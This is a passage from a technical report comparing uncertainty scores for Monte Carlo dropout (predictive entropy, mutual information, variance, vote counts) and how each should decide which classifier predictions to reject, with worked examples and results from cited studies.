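which measures only the doubt within the passes. For B, the entropies of the two passes are 0.199 and 0.688, so the expected entropy is 0.443. For A and C, where the passes are identical, it equals the predictive entropy. If one pass gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the expected entropy is zero even though the passes could not disagree more.

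Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

Researchers in active learning, where a model chooses which examples a person should label next, call this score BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is 0 for A and C and 0.119 for B. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) describes it as the information one would expect to gain about the weights by learning the input's true label. If every plausible setting of the weights gives the same prediction, as for input A, learning the label gives no reason to prefer one setting over another, even if that prediction is unsure.

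Under the usual interpretation, predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, expected entropy the aleatoric part and mutual information the epistemic part. This assumes that the passes sample something close to a posterior, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. The scores can still be computed from any set of passes.

Neither term can be negative, so mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy. Mutual information must therefore be low when the average prediction is confident, and for C it could not have been above 0.325 whatever the individual passes were. It also cannot exceed $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of passes. With two passes it is at most 0.693, although predictive entropy can reach 6.9 with a thousand classes.

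Smith and Gal showed how predictive entropy and mutual information differ, using images halfway between two handwritten digits. They made some by blending the pixels of both images, which produces a faint double exposure unlike any real digit. They made others by blending the images' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to short codes and reconstructs them. These reconstructions look like real handwriting that could be either digit. Over 3,000 random pairs, mutual information separated the two types of image, but predictive entropy did not. In the worked example, entropy was high wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the realistic blend and peaked along the pixel blend, where the network had seen nothing similar.

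They also tested whether the scores could detect adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. They tried to tell altered photographs of cats and dogs from ordinary and noisy ones, using 20 passes with dropout before the last layer only. Under one strong attack, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73, while predictive entropy had 0.07, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. The altered images had lower entropy than the normal ones because the attack pushes the network towards a confident answer. Under a weaker attack, mutual information reached only 0.56, and about 0.50 when they counted only the attacks that changed the predicted class. Mutual information can therefore detect some altered images that entropy misses, but not reliably.

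Both scores can also miss the same input. When Smith and Gal decoded points far from the codes of the training digits, they found meaningless shapes that the dropout network classified with high confidence, one of them as a 2. If every pass gives the same confident answer, predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information are all close to zero.

### Variance over the passes

Predictive variance measures disagreement without logarithms. One version follows the predicted class $\hat c$ alone, and the other averages over all classes:

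$$V_{\hat c} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{t,\hat c} - \bar p_{\hat c}\right)^2, \qquad V_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{t,k} - \bar p_k\right)^2.$$

With two classes, $V_{\hat c}$ and $V_{\text{mean}}$ are equal, because any probability that one class gains, the other loses. Both are 0.04 for B, where the top probability lies 0.2 above or below its mean, and 0 for A and C. A single variance is therefore enough for the two-class astronomy classifier in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*. With more classes, the two variances can differ. For example, if the predicted class has probability 0.6 in every pass while the remaining 0.4 shifts between other classes, $V_{\hat c}$ is zero and $V_{\text{mean}}$ is positive.

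Some software divides by $T-1$ instead of $T$ when it computes the variance, which doubles the result for two passes. This does not change the ranking if every input gets the same number of passes. Variance, entropy and mutual information all measure uncertainty, so the system has to reject the inputs with the highest values, or negate the values before using them as confidences.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) tested the standard deviation over passes, averaged over the classes, which is closely related to the class-mean variance. They considered this score rather ad hoc, and it performed poorly. Starting with 20 labelled handwritten digits, they repeatedly used a score to choose ten more for labelling. Reaching a 5% test error took 335 images with mutual information, 355 with predictive entropy, 695 with the mean standard deviation and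 835 with random selection. These figures are averages of only three runs, and the task differs from rejection because an image can be worth labelling without being likely to cause an error.

### Scores that count votes

Vote-based scores reduce each pass to its top class. If $n_k$ passes vote for class $k$, then

$$\text{variation ratio} = 1 - \frac{\max_k n_k}{T}, \qquad \text{vote entropy} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{T}\ln\frac{n_k}{T}.$$

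Seven votes for cat and three for dog give a variation ratio of 0.3 and a vote entropy of 0.61. For B, both passes vote for the same class, so both scores are zero even though the passes differ by 0.4. Both scores are also zero for C, and for A if the software breaks ties by choosing the first class listed.

*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) divides vote entropy by its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and illustrates it with coloured coins. Four models estimate the probability of heads for each colour:

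- For red the estimates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. All four models vote heads, and the normalised vote entropy is 0.
- For blue they are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. The vote splits evenly, and the vote entropy is 1.
- For green they are 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The vote is three to one, and the vote entropy is 0.81.

Votes depend only on whether each estimate is above or below 0.5. The blue estimates differ by no more than 0.1, yet blue has the highest vote entropy. Mutual information reverses the order of blue and green, with 0.005 for blue and 0.085 for green, because the green estimates are much further apart. When choosing training examples, the focus on crossing 0.5 is deliberate, since a better estimate is of little use if it leaves the classification unchanged. For rejection, however, it produces ties. Ten passes allow at most ten values of the variation ratio, and many inputs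 in an easy test set will have a value of exactly zero, so the system can order them only arbitrarily.

Studies also use the name "variation ratio" for different quantities. Gal and colleagues define it as $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$, which depends only on the largest averaged probability. By that definition A, B and C have values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, instead of zero for all three. Another version draws a random class from each pass's probabilities and counts how often each class is drawn. It converges to Gal and colleagues' version as $T$ grows. Because the definitions differ, a comparison that includes a variation ratio is clear only if it gives the formula.

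| Score | A | B | C | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest averaged probability | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | A |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.325 | A |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.443 | 0.325 | A |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.119 | 0 | B |
| Predictive variance (either version) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | B |
| Variation ratio and vote entropy (counted votes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no order |

Mutual information and variance also give A and C the same score, although A is a 50/50 prediction and C is a fairly confident one. Whether a system should reject A or B first depends on the purpose of the rejection. Every score uses the same six pairs of numbers, so the disagreement in the table comes entirely from the formulas.

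### Variance as an approximation to mutual information

Variance and mutual information agree in the table for a reason. Smith and Gal showed that variance is the leading term of a series for mutual information. The steps are short. Mutual information equals

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}\ln p_{t,k} - \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k\right).$$

Near $p = 1$, $\ln p$ is approximately $p - 1$, so $p \ln p$ is approximately $p^2 - p$. The linear terms cancel because the average of $p_{t,k}$ over the passes is $\bar p_k$. Each class then contributes the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance. To this order, mutual information is the sum of the class variances, or $K$ times $V_{\text{mean}}$. Smith and Gal offered this as a possible explanation of why variance, which earlier work had adopted without much justification, worked fairly well.

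The approximation is rough because most classes have probabilities far from 1. At $p = 0.05$ the logarithm is −3.0, while the substitute $p - 1$ is −0.95. For B, the class variances sum to 0.08, about a third below the exact mutual information of 0.119.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy around the averaged probabilities instead. The second derivative of $-p\ln p$ is $-1/p$, and the first-order terms vanish because deviations from an average sum to zero. This gives

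$$I \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{V_k}{2\bar p_k},$$

where $V_k$ is the variance of class $k$ over the passes. For B the sum is $0.04/1.5 + 0.04/0.5 = 0.107$, much closer to 0.119. (Toure and Stephens divide their variances by $T-1$, which would give 0.213 with two passes but hardly matters with thirty.) The same change in probability counts for more in an unlikely class, since moving from 0.01 to 0.05 carries more information than moving from 0.51 to 0.55.

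Each term of the sum, $C_k = V_k/(2\bar p_k)$, is one class's share of the disagreement. For B the shares are 0.027 for the predicted class and 0.080 for the other. The exact shares, each the average over passes of $p_{t,k}\ln(p_{t,k}/\bar p_k)$, are 0.027 and 0.092. Toure and Stephens prefer the approximate share $C_k$ because the exact share tends to zero as a class becomes rare. The sum of the $C_k$ and mutual information ranked 7,948 test photographs of retinas almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

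The shares are useful when some errors are more serious than others. Toure and Stephens graded the retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease on a four-point scale and treated the two most severe grades as critical. They measured the fraction of critical cases that the system answered but labelled safe, averaged over all coverages. This was 0.285 when rejecting by the larger $C_k$ of the two critical grades, 0.436 with mutual information, and 0.639 with one minus the largest averaged probability. Part of the gain comes from specifying which classes matter, information that the general scores do not use, so the result does not show that $C_k$ would find more errors overall.

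The gain also depended on the network. Those figures come from a Bayesian network that learns a distribution over its weights. With MC dropout, at a dropout rate of 0.3 and 30 passes, the same $C_k$ score gave 0.419 and mutual information gave 0.425, which is nearly the same. A different score did far better, at 0.197. It combines the $C_k$ of a safe class and a critical class only when probability shifts from one to the other between passes.

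Toure and Stephens attribute the change to skewness. If a class has a small average probability but a few passes give it a large one, the next term of the expansion becomes important. They recommend distrusting $C_k$ when that term exceeds 30% of the main one. This check is useful, but it misses errors that come from later terms. In B, the two passes are symmetric around their mean, so the next term is zero, but the approximation is still 10% too low. Errors also add up over many classes. On CIFAR-100 with MC dropout, the sum of the $C_k$ was 1.89 times the exact mutual information.

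### Where the variance score fails

The factor $1/\bar p_k$ that the plain variance lacks matters most when there are many classes. Let $q$ be the probability of the top class, and suppose that its log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, vary between passes with variance $s^2$. A small change in the log-odds changes $q$ by $q(1-q)$ times as much, so

$$V_{\hat c} \approx q^2(1-q)^2 s^2.$$

The formula is symmetric around 0.5. A top probability of 0.05 and one of 0.95 both give $0.0023\,s^2$, while a top probability of 0.5 gives $0.0625\,s^2$. With two classes this is harmless, because the top probability never falls below 0.5 and the variance shrinks steadily as it rises. With a thousand classes, the top probability can be only 0.05. Such a prediction is very uncertain, but it gets the same variance score as one with a top probability of 0.95.

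Toure and Stephens prove a related bound that does not require the noise to be small. However much the raw outputs vary, the variance of a class probability cannot exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, where $\bar p_k$ is its average. This limit is 0.25 when the average is 0.5, and 0.0475 when it is 0.05 or 0.95.

Extending the calculation to all the classes shows which scores share the defect. Suppose that every raw output varies independently between passes with the same small variance $v$. Then the variance of class $k$ is about $v\,\bar p_k^2\,(1 - 2\bar p_k + \sum_j \bar p_j^2)$, and putting this into Toure and Stephens's expansion gives

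$$I \approx \frac{v}{2}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k^2\right).$$

The table applies these formulas to three predictions over a thousand classes. All values are multiples of $v$.

| Averaged probabilities | Variance of predicted class | Sum of class variances | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for the top class, the rest spread evenly | 0.0023 | 0.0032 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 for each of two classes | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
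| 0.95 for the top class, the rest spread evenly | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.049 |

Summing or averaging the variances over the classes barely helps, because the nearly uninformed prediction still looks about as safe as the confident one. Mutual information ranks the three predictions sensibly, and its values differ by a factor of ten although the raw outputs vary by the same amount in every row. When that variation is similar across inputs, mutual information mostly measures how spread out the average prediction is, much as predictive entropy does.

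The assumption of equal noise probably makes the variance score look better than it is. As the previous section explained, the spread from dropout tends to grow with the size of the network's outputs, and confident predictions tend to have large outputs. In that case, the prediction at 0.95 would have a higher variance than the one at 0.05, and the system would reject the prediction at 0.95 first.

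A recent proposal removes part of the problem. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, treat the sampled probabilities as draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Its strength parameter, which grows as the draws cluster together, can be estimated from the predicted class alone:

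$$S = \frac{\bar p_{\hat c}(1-\bar p_{\hat c})}{V_{\hat c}} - 1, \qquad u = \frac{K}{|S|}.$$

The uncertainty $u$ rises with the ratio of the variance to its upper bound. With two classes, this ratio is exactly twice Toure and Stephens's approximation to mutual information, so the two scores rank inputs identically if both divide the variance by $T$. With more classes the symmetry returns, because $\bar p_{\hat c}(1-\bar p_{\hat c})$ has the same value when $\bar p_{\hat c}$ is 0.05 as when it is 0.95. Hoblos and colleagues tested the score on handwritten digits (ten classes) and passenger records from the *Titanic* (two classes). The median uncertainty was 0.33 on ordinary test digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. They did not report whether the score ranked wrong predictions below correct ones.

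The defect's effect depends on how often the top averaged probability falls below 0.5. This is rare for an accurate ten-class classifier. It is more common on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and may help explain the weak results of variance scores there.

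## Which score should decide a rejection

The scores in the last section differ in which of three inputs they reject first. Those computed from the averaged probabilities reject input A, for which both passes give (0.5, 0.5). Mutual information and variance reject input B, for which the passes differ. If the aim is to minimise errors among the answered inputs, decision theory gives a standard argument for rejecting A first. The argument relies on a few assumptions, and an epistemic score can help only where one of them fails.

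### Chow's rule and the averaged prediction

Suppose that someone knew the right weights $\omega$ for the network. Input $x$ would then belong to class $k$ with probability $p_k(x, \omega)$, and predicting class $c$ would be wrong with probability $1 - p_c(x, \omega)$. Nobody knows the weights, but the distribution $q$ expresses a belief about them, so the probability of an error is the average of $1 - p_c(x, \omega)$ over $q$. The stochastic passes estimate this average as $1 - \bar p_c$. It is smallest for the class with the largest averaged probability, which gives

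$$\text{expected error}(x) = 1 - \max_k \bar p_k(x).$$

Disagreement between the passes affects the expected error only through the averaged probabilities, so two inputs with the same averages have the same expected error whether or not their passes agree.

If every error incurs the same loss and every rejection incurs the same loss, rejecting the inputs with the highest expected error gives the lowest expected selective risk at any coverage. Chow established the general rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970): reject an input when its largest class probability falls below a threshold. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the underlying model as minimising the expected loss from errors and rejections. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses, so if a rejection incurs a fifth of the loss of an error, the system should reject an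 input whenever its largest averaged class probability is below 0.8.

For A, B and C the expected errors are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Rejecting A leaves an average of 0.175 on the other two inputs. Rejecting B, which has the highest mutual information, leaves 0.30. Rejecting an input at random would leave 0.283 on average, so mutual information does slightly worse than chance here. It doesn't measure error due to ambiguity, which accounts for all of A's expected error.

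The same order also gives the lowest expected AURC, which penalises errors most heavily near the top of the ranking. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) proved this for any loss, not only the error count, in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*.

### Uncertainty measures built from a loss

They start from the proper scoring rule, a loss for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Each such loss yields three measures of uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of predicting with the averaged probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the forecaster knew the true class probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities.

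With the logarithmic loss, the three measures are predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information. With the Brier loss, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, the epistemic part is the sum of the class variances. With the zero-one loss, which counts errors, the total is exactly $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$, and the other two are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \max_k p_{t,k}\right), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_k p_{t,k} - p_{t,\hat c}\right),$$

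where $\hat c$ is the class with the largest averaged probability. A fourth input, D, helps to show how the zero-one measures behave. One pass gives it (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.2, 0.8).

| Input | Total (zero-one) | Aleatoric (zero-one) | Epistemic (zero-one) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.119 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
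| D | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.275 |

The zero-one epistemic uncertainty of B is zero because both passes favour the same class, so learning which pass is right would not change the prediction for B, though it would for D.

Hofman and colleagues conclude that a selective classifier should reject by total uncertainty, computed with the loss the user wants to keep low. They tested this on CoverType, a dataset for predicting forest type, using a random forest of 20 decision trees instead of a sampled neural network. They used 10,000 test examples and ran the experiment three times. For each of the three losses, the matching total uncertainty gave the best rejection curve, most clearly when the loss was the count of errors. Rejecting by aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty did worse. They found the same pattern on a second dataset, of poker hands.

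On CIFAR-10 the three total measures performed almost identically. The two most likely classes together held 98.9% of the probability on average, which left little room for the measures to rank inputs differently. These experiments support the decision argument but provide little evidence about dropout. The argument covers only how to use the passes and does not guarantee that running them beats softmax response.

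Mutual information did better at out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from a source other than the training data. Hofman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10 and tested whether epistemic uncertainty separated the CIFAR-10 test images from those of other datasets. They used 20 passes with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. Against CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 0.829 for mutual information, 0.822 for the Brier measure and 0.702 for the zero-one measure. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.860, 0.852 and 0.762 on the same three measures.

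Mutual information scored 0.969 and the Brier measure 0.580 for a dropout network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign images. The variance score's weakness with many classes probably explains much of that gap. All these comparisons are among epistemic measures, so they don't show whether mutual information would have beaten predictive entropy or softmax response.

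Different scores suit the two tasks because a detector of inputs unlike the training data should accept an ambiguous digit as familiar, while a selective classifier should reject it.

### When the averaged probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule needs the true class probabilities, and a network provides only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) gives an example with two classes in which the estimates for one are too high where the classes overlap, and those for the other are too low. No single threshold then produces the best rejection region, but a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second can.

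They tested class-specific thresholds on 5,820 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland with five types of field. At rejection rates up to 20%, these thresholds gave higher accuracy on answered pixels than a single threshold, for both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. However, they set the thresholds on the same pixels they used for the comparison. Five thresholds will nearly always fit such data at least as well as one, so the size of the gain is unreliable.

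Chow's 1970 paper also suggests a way to check the probabilities, since it showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. When the probabilities are right, the average expected error of the answered inputs predicts the selective risk without labels. If the predicted risk is 17.5% but the measured risk on a labelled sample is 30%, the probabilities are too confident.

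Overconfidence alone does not damage the ranking. An epistemic score can improve on the averaged probability only if disagreement between passes predicts which inputs with the same averaged probability have higher error rates. Suppose 200 inputs all have a largest averaged probability of 0.8. The passes agree on half of them, which have a 10% error rate, and disagree on the other half, which have a 30% error rate. The averaged probability matches the overall accuracy of 80% but cannot rank these inputs. Rejecting the half with disagreement would reduce the error rate on the accepted inputs from 20% to 10%.

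If $q$ were the right belief about the weights, both halves would have a 20% error rate and the disagreement would be useless for ranking. The Bayesian justification of MC dropout is therefore a reason to reject by the averaged probability. Mutual information can improve on the averaged probability only if the Bayesian interpretation, or another premise of the argument, is wrong.

As the earlier section on the Bayesian interpretation explained, there is good reason to doubt it, because the user's choice of dropout rate largely sets how much the passes disagree. A method from 2026, *JUCAL*, addresses the same problem in ensembles of separately trained networks, whose disagreement also depends on training settings that nobody chose for that purpose. With too much regularisation, for example, ensembles usually overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. JUCAL adjusts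 the two separately and then averages as before. In this report's notation, with $z_t$ the raw outputs of member $t$ and $\bar z$ their mean, the adjusted prediction is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar z + c_2\, z_t}{c_1}\right).$$

Setting $c_1$ above 1 makes every member less certain. Setting $c_2$ above 1 increases the members' differences from their mean, and setting it to 0 removes them. JUCAL tries a grid of values for both and keeps the pair that gives the highest probability to the true labels of a held-out set.

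Changing $c_2$ can reorder inputs. For example, with two classes and two members, an input for which both members give a gap of 1 between the raw outputs has an averaged top-class probability of 0.731. A second input with gaps of 6 and 0 has an average of 0.749, so it ranks higher. Setting $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$ changes the second input's gaps to 9 and −3 and lowers its average to 0.524, while the first input stays at 0.731. The usual alternative, temperature scaling, divides the raw outputs behind the averaged prediction by one constant, and it had no effect on ranking measures in the JUCAL experiments.

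The main experiments used ensembles of 5 and 50 fine-tuned language models on twelve text-classification datasets (six tasks, each in a full and a 10% version). On most of the datasets, JUCAL lowered the error rate averaged over all rejection rates (AURC under another name). Part of the improvement may not require treating the two components separately, since rescaling each member before averaging, which uses only $c_1$, also improved the separation between classes on every dataset. The paper describes itself as preliminary and notes that its held-out sets were rather large.

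The formula can be used with dropout passes, but a single constant can only enlarge differences that already exist. In the regression tests of Djupskås and colleagues, the spread from dropout was no wider in the gap than near the data. Multiplying it by $c_2$ would have widened the intervals everywhere, and the gap would have stood out no more than before.

### Inputs from another source

For a photograph of a tractor, a classifier that knows only cats and dogs is certain to be wrong, whatever its averaged probabilities. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that an input belongs to none of the known classes, the expected error becomes

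$$\pi(x) + \big(1 - \pi(x)\big)\left(1 - \max_k \bar p_k\right).$$

An epistemic score can be evidence about $\pi(x)$. If A certainly comes from the training source, its expected error is still 0.5. B's expected error exceeds that once the probability that B is foreign passes one third, and a system should then reject B first. Disagreement can therefore outweigh ambiguity if it is a strong enough sign of a foreign input. Foreign inputs must also be fairly common, since otherwise most disagreement will come from familiar ones.

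Total uncertainty often rises on foreign inputs too. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Total uncertainty was higher on the polygons both for an ensemble and for a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around one network's trained weights. Almost all of the increase was epistemic for the Laplace approximation, while both the aleatoric and epistemic parts rose for the ensemble. A rule based on predictive entropy could therefore have detected a change with either method. Mutual information has a clearer advantage when unusual inputs produce confident average predictions, as under the strong adversarial attack that Smith and Gal tested.

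### Errors and abstentions that differ in cost

Missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Chow (1957) already allowed for this by giving separate weights to different types of error, to rejection and to correct recognition. If $L_{k,c}$ is the cost of predicting class $c$ when the truth is $k$, the expected cost of the best prediction is

$$\min_c \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{k,c}\,\bar p_k.$$

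The system should rank inputs by this quantity, which still depends only on the averaged probabilities. Suppose the first class in the example is "benign" and the second "malignant", and a missed malignant case costs 10 and a false alarm 1. Predicting "malignant" then has the lowest expected cost for all three inputs, at 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.9 for C. The system should therefore reject C first, then B, then A, which reverses the order for equal costs. Unequal costs are thus no reason to use mutual information, and a score designed for critical classes, such as Toure and Stephens's, should have to outperform this expected cost.

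The right score also depends on what happens to rejected inputs. Selective risk counts only the errors among answered inputs, so a rejected input adds no error. Suppose rejected inputs go to an expert who knows the true class probabilities but sees only the input. The expert would also be wrong about A half the time, so rejecting A gains nothing. Handing over an input reduces the expected errors by its zero-one epistemic uncertainty, which in the table is 0.30 for D and zero for the other three. An epistemic score is then the right one, but not mutual information, which would also lead to rejecting B. If the expert can order a biopsy or look up a patient's history, ambiguity in the input is no longer an obstacle, and the argument for total uncertainty applies again.

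Epistemic uncertainty can also matter when errors do more harm if they occur together. On a thousand ambiguous digits, each with an even chance of being either of two classes, a classifier will get about 500 wrong, rarely more than 40 above or below that. On a thousand similar inputs where two equally plausible models give opposite answers with full confidence, the expected number of errors is again 500, but the actual number is either none or all of them. Chow's rule treats the two batches alike because it adds up expected errors. Someone who could tolerate scattered mistakes but not the failure of a whole batch would reject the second batch first.

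### Learning the rule from dropout statistics

A system can learn from labelled data how to use both the mean and the spread. Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu (2019) did this for two-class problems in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*. They ran 100 stochastic passes per input and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the predicted probability. Their rule rejects an input if its mean is too close to 0.5 or its standard deviation is too high, with separate limits for the two predicted classes. They set the four limits with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to minimise errors while rejecting no more than a chosen share of inputs.

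Yildirim and colleagues tested the rule on ten small public datasets, allowing it to reject between 10% and 25% of the inputs, and averaged the results over 32 repetitions. The learned rule was nearly always the best, with accuracy on answered inputs up to 6.65% higher than that of the alternatives. On one dataset it fitted its training data perfectly but did worse than the standard deviation alone, which they attribute to overfitting.

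Rejecting by the standard deviation alone came second. Rejecting by the mean alone did about as well as rejecting at random, which conflicts with Chow's rule. The networks' probabilities must then have contained almost no information about their errors, which would be unusual for a working classifier. The datasets had only 208 to 2,584 examples, and the experiment divided each into four parts, so the result needs replication on larger data before it can justify preferring the standard deviation.

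A second version of the rule adds costs, and was applied to a week of card purchases at three online shops. Approving a legitimate purchase earned 0.2 times its value, approving a fraudulent one lost 2.4 times its value, and blocking a legitimate one lost 3 times its value. A manual review cost $3. The learned rule earned up to 23% more than standard practice, or as much as $40,570 in the week.

The alternatives rejected purchases at random, by standard deviation, by value, or by value times standard deviation. None of them used the expected cost, which is simple to compute here. A review is cheaper than approval when $2.4 f t > 3$, where $f$ is the averaged probability of fraud and $t$ is the value in dollars. For a purchase of $79.29, the average at the shop selling digital goods, this holds when $f$ exceeds 1.6%. The experiment shows that a rule that accounts for costs beats rules that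 ignore them or handle them crudely, but the gain could have come without using the standard deviation.

### Objections to the entropy decomposition

Wimmer and colleagues question whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, even given a perfect posterior. They list properties that a measure of ignorance should have and show that mutual information lacks several of them. Suppose a model's belief about the probability of heads is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. Its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1, and its expected entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum when the model instead puts half its belief on a probability of exactly 0 and half on exactly 1. That belief is far from complete ignorance, since it rules out everything in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information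 measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

Mutual information also depends on where the belief lies. A belief spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 has higher mutual information than an equally wide one spread from 0.3 to 0.7. But the first has a mean of 0.65 and an expected error of 0.35, while the second has a mean of 0.5 and an expected error of 0.5. Rejecting by mutual information would therefore reject the belief with the lower expected error first, the same mistake as with A and B.

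Their objection to predictive entropy as a measure of total uncertainty has no such consequence. Predictive entropy gives the same value to complete ignorance and to the two-point belief because it depends only on the average. A prediction is wrong half the time in both cases, so a rejection score should treat them alike.

Later work has looked for better epistemic measures. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which several of the same researchers wrote, addresses the criticism, and Hofman and colleagues cite it as showing that the Brier measure has desirable properties. But the Brier measure shares the variance score's weakness when there are many classes. Hofman and colleagues also describe a 2024 proposal by Schweighofer and colleagues that no longer compares each sampled prediction with the average of the samples. A measure can satisfy axioms about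 ignorance and still rank errors badly, because the axioms don't constrain how it ranks errors.

Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues support the same conclusion. They reduced the resolution of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels, and accuracy collapsed. Expected entropy rose, but mutual information stayed very low and almost constant, except with the Laplace approximation on MNIST. Across their tests, total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly, but its division into expected entropy and mutual information often looked implausible. Given a mix of sharp and blurred images, a rule based on predictive entropy would reject many of the blurred ones, while one based on mutual information would barely distinguish them from the sharp ones.

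## Dropout rate, number of passes and cost

Anyone who uses MC dropout has to choose the dropout rate, which layers to apply it to, and how many passes to run. The rate and the layers can change the order in which a system rejects inputs. The number of passes mainly affects how much compute is needed, and passes beyond the first ten or so add little benefit.

### How the rate changes the order of the scores

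For a single linear layer with the usual rescaling, the variance over masks is proportional to $p/(1-p)$, which is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.5. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* tests this on a linear layer with 500 weights, trained to output values around 10. The predicted variance is 0.050 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki measured 0.058 and 0.214 on data with little noise, and 0.076 and 0.249 on noisier data. Their formula also implies that the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of units.

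If the variance of every input grows ninefold, a ranking by variance stays the same. That holds for the raw outputs of one linear layer, but not for the averaged probability, because softmax is non-linear. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier uses dropout only before its last layer. For one photograph, two units contribute 2 and 1 to the gap between the raw outputs for cat and dog, so the gap is 3. For another, a hundred units contribute 0.02 each, and the gap is 2. The variance of the first gap is 125 times that of the second at every rate, but the averaged probabilities of "cat" change places:

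| Dropout rate | $p/(1-p)$ | Gap of 3 from two units | Gap of 2 from a hundred units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary pass) | 0 | 0.953 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.936 | 0.881 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.918 | 0.880 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.840 | 0.879 |

At a dropout rate somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4, the system starts to reject the first photograph before the second. The higher rate penalises predictions that depend on two units, which improves the ranking only if such predictions are wrong more often.

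If non-linear layers follow the dropout layer, a higher rate no longer multiplies every input's variance by the same factor. A ReLU unit, for example, passes on the spread in its input if the input is well above zero and blocks it if the input is well below. The rate also affects training. When Verdoja and Kyrki fitted a small network to a noisy constant, training set the last layer's weights to zero and left the constant in the bias, which dropout doesn't affect, so the spread vanished. Without that bias, the spread was the same everywhere and grew with the rate.

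The dropout rate hardly mattered in two experiments. In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) varied it from 0.1 to 0.5 in a news article classifier that used dropout only before its last layer. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. After they removed the 40% of articles with the least certain predictions, F1 was between 0.948 and 0.950 at all five rates. Softmax response reached 0.974 on the same test, so tuning the rate would not have closed the gap.

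Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tried dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on artificial two-class data with two input features. The classes overlapped, so the best possible classifier could reach only 74% accuracy. The rate made little difference except in the smallest networks, with one hidden layer of 20 units, where higher rates lowered accuracy and worsened calibration.

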